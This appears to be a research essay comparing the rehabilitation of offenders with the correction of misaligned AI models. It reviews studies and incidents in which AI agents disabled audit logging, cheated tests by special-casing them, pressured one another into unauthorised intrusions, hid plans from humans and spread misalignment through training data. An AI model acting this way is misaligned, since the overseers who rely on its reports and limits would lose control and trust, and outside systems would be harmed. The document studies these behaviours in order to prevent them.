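The Ministry of Justice's *Evaluating Circles of Support and Accountability (CoSA) in England and Wales* (2026) compared 533 men who started circles between 2005 and 2020 with more than 47,000 similar men who had none. Analysts matched the two groups using 189 variables, including criminal history, housing, relationships and sexual interests. Over five years, 38 per cent of those who started circles committed a proven offence of any kind, compared with 37 per cent of the comparison group. The figures for sexual offences were 33 and 32 per cent.

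The Ministry concludes that there is no clear evidence that circles did or did not have an effect. This is too cautious about large effects. The margin of error allows for a reduction in sexual reoffending of about 3 percentage points, or roughly a tenth. And if circles had cut sexual reoffending by 70 per cent, as in the Canadian pilot, the core members' rate without them would have been:

33% ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 110%

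which is impossible. Even to have halved it, the circles would need to have taken men who were twice as likely to reoffend as their matches.

Volunteers' monitoring could hide some of the benefit of circles, because the Ministry's definition of sexual offences includes breaches of court orders, which volunteers are well placed to notice and report. Circles may also pick the loneliest men, an unmeasured difference that could hide some of the benefit if these men are more likely to reoffend. A moderate benefit is therefore still possible.

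The setting may also matter. A circle probably added less in England, where core members were already under police or probation supervision, than in Canada, where they had none. But in Minnesota most of the men were under intensive supervision and the circles still seemed to help, though chance may have exaggerated the benefit.

Some results looked better among the 315 or so men who completed their circles. Those who reoffended sexually were less likely to go to prison for their first new sexual offence (40 per cent against 52 per cent). However, this was one of three significant results among more than 30 comparisons, and chance alone would produce one or two. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of Justice Data Lab statistics* (2025) had already asked the Ministry to give better reasons for not correcting for multiple comparisons.

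### Mentoring and wraparound services

The effect of a mentor is difficult to isolate because programmes for released prisoners often provide many other kinds of help too. A Minnesota programme for men at high risk of breaking their release conditions offered mentoring, housing, help with finding work and cognitive behavioural therapy, according to the CSG Justice Center's *Second Chance Act Grantee Receives National Criminal Justice Association Award* (2017). In a randomised trial, participants had fewer rearrests but were no less likely to be reconvicted or to return to prison. It is unclear how much, if at all, the mentors contributed to the reduction in rearrests.

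Doleac's 2018 review describes more encouraging results from a scheme for non-violent young offenders that combined group mentoring with lessons on virtue. Participants reoffended less than those given community service. This is a little surprising, since bringing young offenders together can worsen their behaviour. The mentors or the lessons may have outweighed the influence of the other teenagers.

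Some mentors have given up crime themselves, like the former gang members who work as counsellors at Homeboy Industries. Frank, the invented burglar, might believe such a man when he says that going straight is possible, and would find him harder to fool. The mentor may also benefit, because he has found a use for his past, as in Maruna's redemption scripts. But if the mentor relapses, he and Frank could start committing crimes together. A trial could test whether such mentors help more than others do by randomly assigning people to mentors with and without criminal records.

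Wraparound services are programmes that try to meet most of a person's needs at once. Doleac's 2018 review found four good evaluations of them. Two showed little or no effect on reoffending. The other two, which covered large federal programmes across the United States, found that reoffending increased. Doleac suggests that such programmes try to do too much and so do nothing well. Alternatively, staff who see more of a person may also see more of his violations. Doleac's 2023 review reached a similarly negative conclusion about wraparound services, but it left out studies of sex offenders, so that conclusion doesn't apply to circles.

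Recent results are mixed. The Ministry of Justice's *HMPPS CFO Activity Hubs report*, published in January 2026, found that support hubs in England had no significant effect on one-year reoffending among 2,343 men who used them. *Concordance Evaluation* (Washburn and Roman, 2026) found that 22.5 per cent of participants in a wraparound programme in St Louis returned to prison within two years, compared with 29.7 per cent of similar people released elsewhere in Missouri.

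The St Louis programme offered places to 754 people, but only 274 took part, and Washburn and Roman counted only those 274 as participants. Even if the programme had no effect and 29.7 per cent of all 754 went back to prison, the participants' rate would be 22.5 per cent if the rate among the other 480 was about 34 per cent. A gap of that size between people who take part and people who don't is quite plausible. There was also no difference in new convictions, so the programme may have helped people keep to their parole rules, or the parole officers in St Louis may have been more lenient.

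### Who the companions are and whether they stay

Circles differ from most wraparound programmes in whom they bring together. A transitional job may put a released prisoner in a crew with five other released prisoners, whereas a circle puts him with four to six volunteers. He may value their company more because they are unpaid.

Circles don't seem to need religious volunteers. Canadian circles recruited mainly from churches, but Minnesota had little success recruiting from churches and relied heavily on students, and its results were still good. The shortage of volunteers limits the programme more than any reluctance among offenders. In Minnesota, many more men wanted a circle than could have one.

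It is harder to tell how long a circle should last. In England and Wales, 33 per cent of the men who completed their circles reoffended within five years, compared with about 46 per cent of those who did not, a figure calculated from the Ministry's totals. This difference does not by itself show that longer circles reduce reoffending. Ending a circle early may lead to reoffending, but reoffending can also end a circle early, because a man arrested in his fourth month may be unable to finish. Men who completed their circles did only slightly better than similar men who had no circle, and the difference could be due to chance.

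If friendship is what restrains a core member, the effect should depend on whether the friendship outlasts the programme. Wilson and colleagues' national study can't test this, because the men were still in their circles throughout the period it covers. The English study followed men until long after most circles would have ended. Core members who reoffended committed their first new offence about a month sooner, on average, than reoffenders in the comparison group. If the circles had worked for a year and the men had then caught up with the comparison group, the core members who reoffended should have taken longer to do so.

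Researchers could ask core members and volunteers after three or four years whether they are still in touch, and then track who reoffends. Asking only at the end of the study would make it hard to tell whether lost contact led to reoffending or resulted from it, because volunteers may well stop seeing a man who has gone back to prison.

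## What happens to AI models among misaligned agents

When an AI model behaves badly, its developers can retrain it until the behaviour stops, but they may then put it to work among models that nobody has corrected. It would then be like a released prisoner who goes back to his old associates. In Charlotte, such company made reoffending more likely. Experiments from 2026 show that messages from other models can change what a model does. They also show that training on another model's output can make a model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways that conflict with what its developers and users intend. But none of these experiments placed a corrected model among misaligned ones, so nobody has tested the parallel directly.

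### Influence with and without learning

The experiments all concern language models, which write text in response to other text. A model's output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and on its context, which is all the text it has to work from, including its instructions and any messages from other models. Developers usually keep the weights fixed while a model is in use. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running a program.

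Other agents can influence a model in two ways. Their messages can enter its context, where they affect it only as long as they stay there. Developers can also train the model on the other agents' output, which changes its weights and can affect every later conversation.

A model with fixed weights that spends a day among misaligned agents begins its next conversation exactly as it was before, unless someone saves the messages and shows them to it again. By contrast, if Frank, the invented burglar, spends a year with his old friends and then moves away, he keeps the memories and habits he formed that year.

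Fixed weights also make causes much easier to study. Researchers can give the same model the same decision with and without a particular message, whereas they can't observe the same man both married and single at the same time. The model's answers vary by chance, so researchers repeat each version many times.

Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, used this method to find out which messages lead agents to break a rule. Agents in a simulated software task exchanged reports and then chose settings. A rule required them to keep audit logging (a record of what the system does) switched on, but they switched it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions. Chidichimo reran 485 of these decisions. With all the messages in place, the agents broke the rule again 98 per cent of the time. After Chidichimo removed a selected group of messages, they broke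 it 9 per cent of the time.

Deleting a single message often had little effect because several messages supported the same action. In those conversations, agents still broke the rule 93 per cent of the time after the most important message was deleted. In about a quarter of cases, the messages that mattered were all the agent's own earlier replies, though most of these replies seemed to build on something another agent had written.

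The task also made a large difference. When agents handled approvals for refunds and data exports, none of 1,800 decisions broke the rule that an independent desk must check the request first.

### Games with a malicious player

In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) looked for a broader change in models than breaking a single rule. They had models play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. In their version, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Three models played five rounds and could talk before each one.

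The researchers measured changes in a "default" player, whose system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) told it to be a competitive game player. In some games its two opponents had the same prompt. In others, one opponent's prompt told it to value cooperation, and the other's told it to win by any means, lying if necessary. Before and after each game, the default player answered yes/no questions about traits such as agreeableness and Machiavellianism, a willingness to manipulate others. The table gives the change in the share of answers that matched each trait, in percentage points:

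| Model and trait | Default opponents | One cooperative and one malicious opponent | System prompt repeated every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B: agreeableness | −17 | −32 | −46 |
| Llama-3.3-70B: Machiavellianism | +6 | +36 | +45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2: agreeableness | −9 | −15 | −29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2: Machiavellianism | +14 | +25 | +38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B: agreeableness | +4 | +3 | −9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B: Machiavellianism | −9 | −8 | +7 |
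| gpt-oss-120b: agreeableness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b: Machiavellianism | 0 | +1 | +2 |

Two of the four models became clearly more antisocial, especially when their opponent was malicious. Qwen became slightly less Machiavellian, and gpt-oss hardly changed.

Repeating the system prompt made things worse for three of the models. Chang and colleagues think this is because the prompt doesn't mention the cooperative traits that a model shows by default; reminding models of those traits worked better. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt describes the model as a competitive game player, so repeating it makes the model more competitive. Repeating a prompt about honesty might have had a different effect.

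The scores also come from a questionnaire at the end of the same conversation. A model that has just spent five rounds bargaining with a liar may keep behaving as it did in the bargaining when it answers the questions, and this doesn't show that it would behave worse in its next task.

### Majorities that outlast their cause

Influence through text can last a long time in a group, even if none of the agents remembers anything. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 agents that all used the same model. Each agent supported one of two opinions, A or B. At every step the researchers picked an agent at random, told it what the others currently thought and asked for its own view. They tried nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, and found that nearly all the results fitted one formula:

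chance of choosing A = ½ × {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here m is the size of the majority, from −1 if everyone supports B to 1 if everyone supports A, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own leaning towards A. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Suppose 45 of the 50 agents support B, so m is −0.8, and β is 2. If the model leans only slightly towards A (h = 0.1), an agent would choose A 60 per cent of the time in an evenly split group, but it chooses A only 6 per cent of the time when facing this majority. That is less than the 10 per cent who support A now, so the minority shrinks until the group settles at about 48 to 2. If the model leans strongly towards A (h = 0.6), an agent facing the same majority chooses A 31 per cent of the time, so the minority grows and the group returns to A.

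De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that supported B whatever the others thought, and later removed them. Adding 35 such agents moved the group to the opposite opinion on whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex, and the group kept that opinion after they were gone. Even 225 couldn't permanently change the group's opinion on renewable energy. The 35 agents made up about two-fifths of the enlarged group, although the researchers say that "small numbers" of adversarial agents can tip a group.

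This study also uses "misaligned" in an unusual sense, to mean the opinion opposite to the one a group reaches from an even split, whether or not that opinion is harmful. So agents that change sides on a disputed political question haven't necessarily become dangerous.

The result fits the point that text influences agents only while they can still see it. The stubborn agents' messages disappeared, but by then the other agents were repeating the same opinion to one another. An agent asked on its own would presumably return to its usual answer. But a corrected model that joined such a group might face a misaligned majority long after whoever created that majority had left.

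### Wrong answers and changed values

Most experiments on conformity use questions with a correct answer. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) gave 2,500 such questions to four small models. Each model answered alone, saw answers attributed to six peers, and then answered again.

When the peers disagreed with one another, models changed 15.6 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the share rose to 62.9 per cent. Peers who all gave the right answer had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that models corrected from 32.7 to 51.5 per cent.

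Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, though they acknowledge that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder. Another weakness of their comparison is that the right answer was already ahead in the divided groups, where three peers gave it and the other three each gave a different wrong answer. Switching to six wrong peers was therefore a bigger change than switching to six right ones. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong.

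Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, found that whole groups can also go wrong, usually agreeing on the wrong answer when most agents started with it. Increasing the group from 6 agents to 24 didn't help, and minorities with the right answer lost at least 71 per cent of the time. Hu argues that to filter out bad peer pressure, a model must be able to tell when its first answer was right, which models do imperfectly.

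This argument applies less well to rules. An agent doesn't need to know any difficult facts to see that switching off the audit log breaks an instruction to keep it on. If it switches the log off anyway, better knowledge wouldn't have helped.

Whether a model goes along with its peers also depends on who they are. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models a wrong answer from seven unanimous peers. The models adopted it 13.3 per cent of the time when the peers had no labels, 16.7 per cent when the peers belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6 per cent when they belonged to another. Some groups were real, such as AI systems and humans, while others were just called Blue and Green. In the human experiment that inspired the study, the figures were 32, 58 and 8 per cent, so people favoured their own group much more than the models did.

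People often resist a wrong majority when one peer answers correctly. Among the models, however, a correct peer from the other group raised conformity to the model's own group to 21.4 per cent. Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of these group effects. Peers from the same model family raised conformity to 16.4 per cent, which was not a statistically significant increase. This result is the most relevant to a corrected model working with uncorrected versions of itself.

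None of this shows a change in values. Changing an answer because seven others disagree can be sensible, since they may have relevant information. Psychologists call this informational conformity, and distinguish it from normative conformity, which means going along with a group to be accepted or to avoid conflict. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) separated the two by asking models whether to display a banana or an apple in a room, a question with no right answer. They told each model that it preferred one fruit and its colleagues preferred the other.

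Four of the six models sided with their colleagues more often when the ballot was public than when it was anonymous. Five did so when they were also told that the vote would affect their later evaluation. The colleagues' opinions were the same in each case, so the models can't have voted differently because they learned something new from them. But a model that publicly votes for its colleagues' choice, the banana, may still prefer the apple. The prompt had also only just assigned that preference, so it was hardly a value.

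A change in values should affect choices the group has never discussed, and it should last after the group's messages are gone. The trait questions in Chang and colleagues' games come closest to testing for the first effect, since they weren't about the games. A model with fixed weights can't keep the change after the messages are gone unless something preserves them or their effects.

### The Hugging Face incident

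In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they had found a way to leave each other messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

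The agents referred to each other as "peers" and to the group as a "collective". They usually shared discoveries freely, even when this didn't help with their own tasks. They also developed rules for working together. An agent could claim a piece of work as its "owner", post HOLD to make others wait, or post VETO to block a plan. These rules often failed, but agents followed them in many cases.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but might show the others how to cheat the scoring system. When one of these agents tried to delay, another told it to "please honor commit", and it apparently went ahead.

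Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in. This partly reflects a selection effect, as when delinquents choose delinquent friends, though peer influence may also have been strong. Many agents found the board because they had tasks they couldn't solve and were already looking for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined. Ninety-seven were interested in how the scoring worked, while only 21 mentioned reasons such as helping peers or the collective. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

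Peers clearly influenced some agents' decisions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because its next step was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one continued. One agent in Wijk and colleagues' report acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

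Other agents refused to take part, and the group's rules occasionally prevented harm. One agent asked permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the first agent dropped it. But Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human, and at most six that considered it. Teams may need members who speak up clearly. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) studied a cooking game with one misaligned player on each team. It found that a team's resilience depended heavily on whether a single message both identified the culprit and explained the problem.

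The incident also shows why deleting messages may not be enough. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the server agents had been using to communicate, which erased an earlier message board. By 8 July agents had started a new one. OpenAI thinks the habit of seeking out other agents came from training that taught models to work together. If so, the habit was in their weights and erasing the board could not remove it, just as moving to a new city could not remove Frank's knowledge of locks.

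About 95 per cent of these agents were copies of an internal research model whose training had reinforced some kinds of cheating, and they ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards. They were not corrected models that had later come under the influence of misaligned ones.

### Training on other models' output

Training can turn a temporary influence into a lasting one. Askin (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied "student" models that learn from the output of a "teacher" model. A student can inherit its teacher's misalignment from data that look harmless, so developers might still pass it on even if they remove every objectionable sentence.

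In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Tagade, Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model's descriptions of itself could have this effect. They began with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject makes a model behave badly on many others. They asked the misaligned model questions about itself and trained an ordinary GPT-4.1 on the answers.

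The second model became slightly more misaligned on average than the one that had written the answers. The extra misalignment appeared in scenarios that tested whether the model would disable monitoring or frame a colleague. Training on an ordinary GPT-4.1's self-descriptions had no similar effect, so the questions alone can't explain the result. Tagade and colleagues tried this with only one model and one set of training data. They suggest that misalignment could spread this way among agents that work together, though someone would have to train a model on the other agents' messages.

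### The missing experiment

Researchers can already correct misaligned models with further training. Tagade and colleagues retrained their misaligned GPT-4.1 on material such as correct medical advice or general knowledge questions. Its average misalignment score fell from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original model's 0.03. In *Emergent Alignment* (2026), retraining restored aligned behaviour at every stage of one misaligned training run. But both studies tested the corrected models alone, not among other agents.

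The group experiments used ordinary models. Most have had safety training, so they are corrected in a loose sense, but before the experiments nobody had measured a particular kind of misbehaviour in them and removed it.

A corrected model might be more vulnerable than an ordinary one if correction hides bad behaviour instead of removing it. The method in *Emergent Alignment* did not work on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave only after a certain trigger, until the trigger had appeared. Tagade and colleagues also found that a GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code described itself almost normally until they asked it to answer in the format of code. Messages from misaligned agents could bring out hidden behaviour in a similar way, much as familiar streets may set off a drug user's cravings. Correction could instead make a model more resistant to such messages, and no experiment has shown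 which is more likely.

Testing this would be fairly simple. Researchers could take an ordinary model, make a copy misaligned and then correct a copy of that. They could test the ordinary and corrected models alone, and then among misaligned copies:

extra vulnerability = rise in the corrected model's violations − rise in the ordinary model's violations

Suppose the corrected model breaks rules 5 per cent of the time alone and 40 per cent among misaligned agents, while the ordinary model goes from 3 to 20 per cent. The corrected model's rate rises by 35 percentage points and the ordinary model's by 17, so the corrected model's extra vulnerability is 18 points. If both rates rose by the same amount, the corrected model's past would make no difference to how easily other agents led it to break rules.

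## Whether a deployment setting can do the work of social bonds

A man who gives up burglary may have a wife, an employer and a routine that help him stay out of trouble. A corrected AI model has none of these, but it does have a deployment context, meaning the instructions, tools, memory, users, other agents and monitoring around it while it is in use. In experiments, small changes to this context have greatly reduced misbehaviour. But some corrected models misbehave again when their surroundings resemble their original training, so part of their apparent reform may depend on the setting.

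### What a model could have instead

Most of the ways in which human ties are supposed to restrain people have at least a rough counterpart for a model with fixed weights:

| What human ties provide | Counterpart for a model |
|---|---|
| Something to lose | Nothing that builds up over time, though instructions can describe consequences |
| Supervision | Reviewers, logs and automatic monitors |
| Daily routine | Limits on tasks and tools |
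| Company | The operator's choice of which agents can send it messages |
| A new identity | A role in its instructions, or a character formed in training |
| Recognition by others | Little, unless its context includes its record or other people's opinion of it |

A marriage may restrain a husband more each year, but a model with fixed weights starts every conversation afresh, so no attachment can build up. The model doesn't age either. When developers replace it with a new one, the change is more like one birth cohort succeeding another than like one person growing older.

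An operator could try to give a model something to lose by telling it that it will be shut down if it breaks a rule, but this might backfire. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) found in *SchemeArena* that agents with a long-term goal such as self-preservation were much more likely to deceive people. Frank, the invented burglar, might also hide his burglaries from his wife for fear of losing her.

Recognition works differently for models because a corrected model's context contains no record of its misbehaviour unless someone puts it there, whereas employers can look up Frank's conviction. Swiss prisoners cheated slightly more after answering questions about their crimes. Researchers could easily test whether reminding a corrected model of its past misbehaviour has a similar effect.

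### Being watched

Supervision has the clearest counterpart. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model made by the company Anthropic, 60 programming tasks that it could not pass honestly, because one of the tests in each task demanded a wrong answer. It could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer it wanted. Ghosh then repeated the tasks with one extra sentence in the instructions:

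| Content of the extra sentence | Tasks on which the model cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| An AI reviewer will check the whole session for cheating | 8 of 60 |
| A person will review the work | 6 of 60 |
| The session is recorded | 6 of 60 |
| Do not special-case tests to make them pass | 1 of 60 |

The model did about as well as before on 30 ordinary tasks, so the extra sentences did not noticeably harm honest work.

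Reminding the model of the rule may explain much of the drop in cheating, along with any fear of getting caught, since the sentence that worked best didn't mention an observer. Ghosh also told the model that its session was recorded but gave it a private tool, falsely described as unrecorded. If only the recording had restrained the model, some of the cheating should have moved to the private tool. The model cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, never through that tool, although the study was too small to rule out a moderate shift.

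The effect lasts only while the sentence is in the instructions. When Ghosh ran the original instructions again, the model cheated on 24 of the 60 tasks. These results come from one model and one kind of cheating. Supervision doesn't always help, since Ruan and colleagues found that several models schemed more when told that someone was monitoring their actions but not their reasoning.

### Tasks and roles

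Limiting a model's work may have an effect similar to that of a daily routine. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the internal activity of three models as they played up to 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost. They found a pattern in this activity that showed how close a model was to its usual character, a helpful assistant. Coding and other well-defined tasks kept models close to that character, while conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature moved them away from it. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, a model drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

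Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to their usual character. Restricting a model to well-defined tasks might therefore prevent some misbehavior, as an early shift keeps a man at home on weeknights. But Ghosh's model cheated on well-defined coding tasks, so restricting the tasks is not enough to prevent all misbehavior.

Assigning a model a role, such as careful accountant, probably changes its behaviour less than changing the work it has to do. *Measure what Matters* (2025) found that the scenario a model faced explained about 39 per cent of the variation in its answers, while its assigned persona explained about 4 per cent. The 4 per cent is a minimum, because a persona may matter in some scenarios and not others.

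Reminding a model of the character it already has may work better, as it did in the games that Chang and colleagues ran. Llama's agreeableness score fell by 46 percentage points when they only repeated its system prompt, but by 6 when they added statements of traits it had shown beforehand. But these statements came from the same collection as the final questionnaire, so they may have improved the model's answers more than its behavior.

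Further training can also change a model's identity. When Tagade and colleagues asked misaligned models "Who are you?" 100 times, most gave many different answers, often naming the wrong developer. Training them to recognise their own writing reduced the misalignment, but so did training them on general knowledge questions. A firmer identity may therefore be a sign of recovery rather than its cause, as critics of identity theories argue about people.

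The same instructions can have opposite effects in different settings. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, simulated groups of ten agents and varied how many had instructions meant to make them behave well. Giving more agents these instructions reduced harmful group behaviour in English but increased it in Japanese. The benefit in English held across three families of models, but the harm in Japanese depended on the model. An operator therefore can't assume that a prompt that works in one language will work in another.

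### Memory in place of attachment

A memory system saves notes from one conversation and adds them to the context of later ones. This lets a model with fixed weights build up something like a relationship with a user, but that relationship can make the model behave worse. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three memory systems in conversations with users who held plausible but false beliefs. Models with memory were more likely to agree unduly with these users, at rates up to 40 per cent higher than when they had the conversation itself in their context.

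Bensal and colleagues mainly blame how these systems save notes. Suppose a user says that antibiotics cure flu and the model explains that they don't. The system may save the user's claim but not the correction, so the model later treats the claim as background information.

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that write their own notes. In tests on one model, fixing the stored note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation. An operator who finds a corrected model's notes about past rule-breaking can delete them, which is not possible with Frank's memories.

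Neither study tested whether memories of honest work make a model more honest. That effect would be the closest parallel to a social bond that strengthens with time.

### Acting on a false description

A model's instructions may also be wrong about its setting. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find hidden information on a fictional company's machine. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. They also weren't told which systems they were allowed to attack.

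The false description doesn't fully explain what happened. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the evidence it had seen, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in its written reasoning only about 1 per cent of the time. Anthropic attributes this to biased reasoning and recklessness.

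To find out what would have stopped the models, Anthropic reran them from points in the original sessions after editing their context. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise:

| Change to the context | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
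| A banner on the site forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Clear limits on what the model was allowed to do made a large difference, but more evidence that the company was real made little, because the model already had that information.

Such limits may need repeating. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when a reminder to stay within the assigned task was the last thing in its context, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. These reruns began after the model had already begun to go wrong, so a reminder at the start might work better or worse.

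Giving a model an acceptable way to stop can also help. Anthropic reran an internal research model from the point where it discovered that its target was gone, and told it that it could abandon the task without penalty if its environment had failed. The model gave up within four turns every time. In another incident, a model had tried to give up eight times, but the command to do so didn't work.

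A model's weights affect its behaviour as well as its setting does. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The setting was the same for all three, so the difference must come from the models themselves, though even the newer models still needed a safer setting.

### When the old surroundings return

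A corrected model may also end up in a setting like the one where it learned to misbehave. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, which made it misaligned on unrelated subjects too. They then corrected it with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. After training on all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard test questions, but the rate was about ten times higher when they asked it to answer in a code template.

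The higher rate was still only 0.41 per cent. In earlier research that Dubiński and colleagues cite, a code-like format raised misaligned answers from 20 to 65 per cent in a GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code and had not been corrected in this way. The correction therefore seems to have removed nearly all the misbehaviour, even in the old surroundings.

The effect was much larger when harmful and good examples were mixed in training. When 20 per cent of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time on the standard test but 22 per cent with the code template. This model had no corrective training afterwards, so it is a less direct parallel to a reformed offender, but real training data may well contain a few bad examples among many good ones.

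Dubiński and colleagues also describe a more realistic case, from research by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues. Some models had learned to cheat during training, which led to wider misbehaviour. Chat-based safety training ended the misbehaviour in chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where the models worked as agents.

A parole officer usually knows which neighbourhood a man should avoid, but a developer may not know which settings will bring back a model's old behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, which was meant to confine the behaviour to role-play. Without the instruction, most of the models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, but some did when told, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". An instruction that forbids bad behaviour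 can trigger it, although a differently worded training instruction did not cause this problem.

### Support or shallow correction

One view is that a good setting is a real support and that needing one is no cause for suspicion. People's behaviour depends on their circumstances too. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) found that context explained two to three times as much of the variation in people's psychological expression as stable differences between them did. Sampson and Laub take a man's desistance seriously even when his marriage helps to sustain it. An operator can also control a model's instructions and tools far more reliably than a wife can control how her husband spends his evenings.

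The opposing view is that a model that behaves well only in certain settings was never properly corrected. Fukui, a psychiatrist who has treated sex offenders for more than twenty years, compares such models to patients who learn to express remorse and write sensible plans for avoiding relapse, but don't change what they do. Their progress in therapy predicts little about how they will behave elsewhere. The same could be true of a model that passes its safety tests, especially if millions of people then use it in ways its developers never tried.

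Which view is right depends partly on why the context changes the model's behavior. A model that stops cheating when told not to is following a relevant instruction, as a good employee would. But a request for an answer in a code template gives a model no reason to offer harmful advice. If the model offers it anyway, the correction was incomplete, even if this happens rarely.

Whether a deployer can rely on the setting also depends on how the model will be used. A company that uses a model only to sort invoices may reasonably rely on it, because the company can keep the setting much the same for years, while a developer that offers a model to the public can't keep it that stable.

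### One model in two settings

Running the same weights on the same tasks in two settings would rule out a selection effect, because the model could not have chosen the better setting. Comparing models already in use would not rule it out, because companies may give the most freedom to the models they trust most.

An experiment could work as follows:

1. Take an ordinary model and a corrected copy of it that passes standard tests.
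2. Give both models the same 200 tasks, each of which offers a chance to break a rule.
3. Run every task in a plain setting and in a supportive one, which states the rules, announces a review, limits the model's tools and lets it stop without penalty.
4. Repeat both settings with a cue from the training that had made the copy misbehave, such as a code template.
5. Record how often each model breaks a rule, how much honest work it completes and whether it admits what it did.

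Researchers should ask models directly about rule-breaking as well as waiting for them to mention it. In Ghosh's first study, the models disclosed all 55 of their cheats when asked for a final report. Before that, Sonnet and a related model had disclosed none of their 52 cheats.

Suppose the models break rules on the following shares of tasks:

| | Plain | Supportive | Plain, with old cue | Supportive, with old cue |
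|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 4% | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| Corrected model | 10% | 3% | 30% | 8% |

The cue raises the corrected model's rate by 20 percentage points in the plain setting and the ordinary model's by only 1:

extra effect of the old cue = (30 − 10) − (5 − 4) = 19 percentage points

This would show that the correction was partly shallow. But the supportive setting would also be a real support, because it cuts the corrected model's rate from 30 to 8 per cent even with the cue present. If the two models had similar rates in all four settings, nothing would suggest that the corrected model depended on its setting more than any other model does.

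Because each model does the same tasks in every setting, researchers can look at which tasks changed. In Ghosh's study, there were 15 tasks on which Sonnet cheated only without the notice about an AI reviewer, and 1 on which it cheated only with the notice. If the notice had no effect, each of these 16 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 1 would be:

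2 × (1 + 16) ÷ 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.0005

A further stage could test for something like attachment. After many sessions in the supportive setting, researchers would remove the support and run the corrected model with and without its saved notes. Without the notes, a model with fixed weights should immediately go back to breaking rules as often as it did without support. If it broke fewer rules with the notes, they would be serving part of the function that a lasting bond is supposed to serve for a person.

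The main threat to such an experiment is that models may recognise it as a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this could make a model behave better, because it is being tested, or worse, because its actions seem to have no real consequences. Even when models were told that they were in real use, *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) estimated a 15 to 55 per cent probability that they took the situation for a test. The probability was higher when the text sounded as if an AI researcher had written it. The tasks should therefore read like requests from ordinary users, and researchers should check whether the supportive setting makes models more likely to take the task for a test than the plain one does.
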